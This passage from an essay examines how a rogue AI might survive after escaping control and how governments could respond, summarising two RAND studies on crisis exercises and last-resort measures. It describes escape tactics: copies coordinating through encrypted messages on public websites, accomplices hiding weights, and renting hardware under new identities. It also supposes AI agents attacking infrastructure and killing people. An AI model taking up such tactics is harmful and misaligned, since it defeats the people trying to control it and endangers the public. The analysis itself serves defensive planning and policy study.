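The AI could partly avoid this problem because its copies need to send each other only text. They could leave encrypted messages on public websites, so that rooms never contact one another directly. Investigators who captured a room might then be able to read the messages but not find the senders. Training a model or running a large experiment across several rooms would require sending too much data for this method to work.

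At $25,000 per H100, replacing the chips in a lost room would cost $2.5 million. To keep a hundred rooms going while losing ten a month, the AI would have to spend $25 million a month on new chips. Renting would be cheaper, but the AI would need a new identity whenever a provider closed an account.

### What officials could not decide

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which people played the president's senior security advisers during an attack by rogue AI. Each run had 11 to 14 participants. About a third were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

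In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

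The participants' first difficulty was that the right response depended on who had attacked. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if the attacker was China, but they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly if it was a rogue AI. They did not think the United States could do both at once.

They were also unsure which systems to shut down, and whether the government could shut down only the dangerous ones. They had no list of the infrastructure that most needed disconnecting, and could not tell how much harm their own emergency measures would do. Once they knew the attacker was an AI, every group wanted to strike back but did not know how. Suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some thought civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed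 to end the crisis.

Participants identified a few steps worth taking whoever the attacker was, including isolating data centres that might be compromised. This supports the fourth premise when the AI is in a few known places. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread.

The exercise is better evidence of how prepared the government is than of how powerful a rogue AI would be, because the scenario assumed that the AI had already succeeded. Each session lasted only two hours. Participants also learned in the second half that an AI was responsible, whereas a real government might have to act before it knew this.

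### Three measures of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer chose three measures that could have global reach and that the country might be able to take quickly and alone.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads at high altitude, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre. This would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre conductor, possibly enough to destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may offer similar protection.

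The field from each explosion would reach at least three-quarters of its maximum strength across only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. The pulses might seriously damage power grids, which would hurt people as well as the AI. Other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks that if the AI's location is known, cutting the power to a data centre or region would probably be better than using warheads.

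Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop the AI from spreading and to prevent its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop announcing the routes that data should take. The United States would need control of nearly all these companies, and many are foreign.
- The 12 organisations that run the root of the domain name system, the internet's address book, could switch it off. Nine are based in the United States. Most look-ups would fail after about a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and use those.
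- Workers could disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 such meeting places and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest meeting places and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain.

A partial internet shutdown would do little to stop copies of the AI from exchanging text, because a slow link can carry it. A shutdown would do more to hinder training across several sites, and it might also stop the AI from earning money or renting more hardware online. But it would harm payments, public safety and much else, and people would have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet.

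The third measure is to release software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the processing power the AI needed, and "hunter/killer" AIs that would find and delete it. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers. A hunter would also have to be capable enough to beat the rogue AI while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements conflict.

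The hunters would have a great advantage in computing power, since they could use entire data centres while the rogue AI might have to take whatever hardware it could find. One per cent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would give them about 17,000 H100-equivalents, more than the AI in the hundred rooms has. This advantage would help most on machines the AI had broken into, where it might have left open the weaknesses it used to get in. It would help less against well-secured machines that an accomplice had bought for the AI.

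Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, because each depends on several conditions that would be hard to meet. He considers the software more promising than the other two, but still highly speculative. He suggests using it first, then an internet shutdown, and the pulse only as a last resort. That order makes sense, because the software needs working data centres to run in and the internet to reach infected machines.

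His conclusion applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide and is clever enough to get round most obstacles. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so his paper is not evidence that those would fail.

### Survival at the price of scale

An AI can survive with almost no hardware. Weights the size of Kimi K3's fit on an ordinary portable drive, which an accomplice could keep hidden for years, so nobody could be sure of finding every copy. But an AI can't do research while it is only stored, and it becomes easier to find as it acquires chips, sites and helpers.

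In the example with independent rooms, 28 rooms remain after a year. Together they have 2,800 H100s, enough to run 28,000 to 84,000 copies, so they would still be dangerous. But they survived because they were not linked, so at worst they are 28 separate groups of 1,000 to 3,000 copies each, and many may be doing the same work.

Whether one such group could do decisive research depends on the kind of research. The group could search for software flaws or design a weapon on paper, since these tasks mostly require thinking. Building the weapon would require materials and helpers that could give the group away. The group would be much worse at improving AI, because one large experiment could occupy its 100 chips for months, while a laboratory with 100,000 chips could run a thousand such experiments at once.

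Waiting would help the group only if its methods improved faster than the defences against it. Better algorithms might let its 100 chips do the work of 1,000 within a few years, but the defenders could use many of the same algorithms on far more hardware. The group could still narrow the defenders' lead by discovering an important method and keeping it secret. That lead might not matter if the group found a weapon that a small team could build and nobody could defend against.
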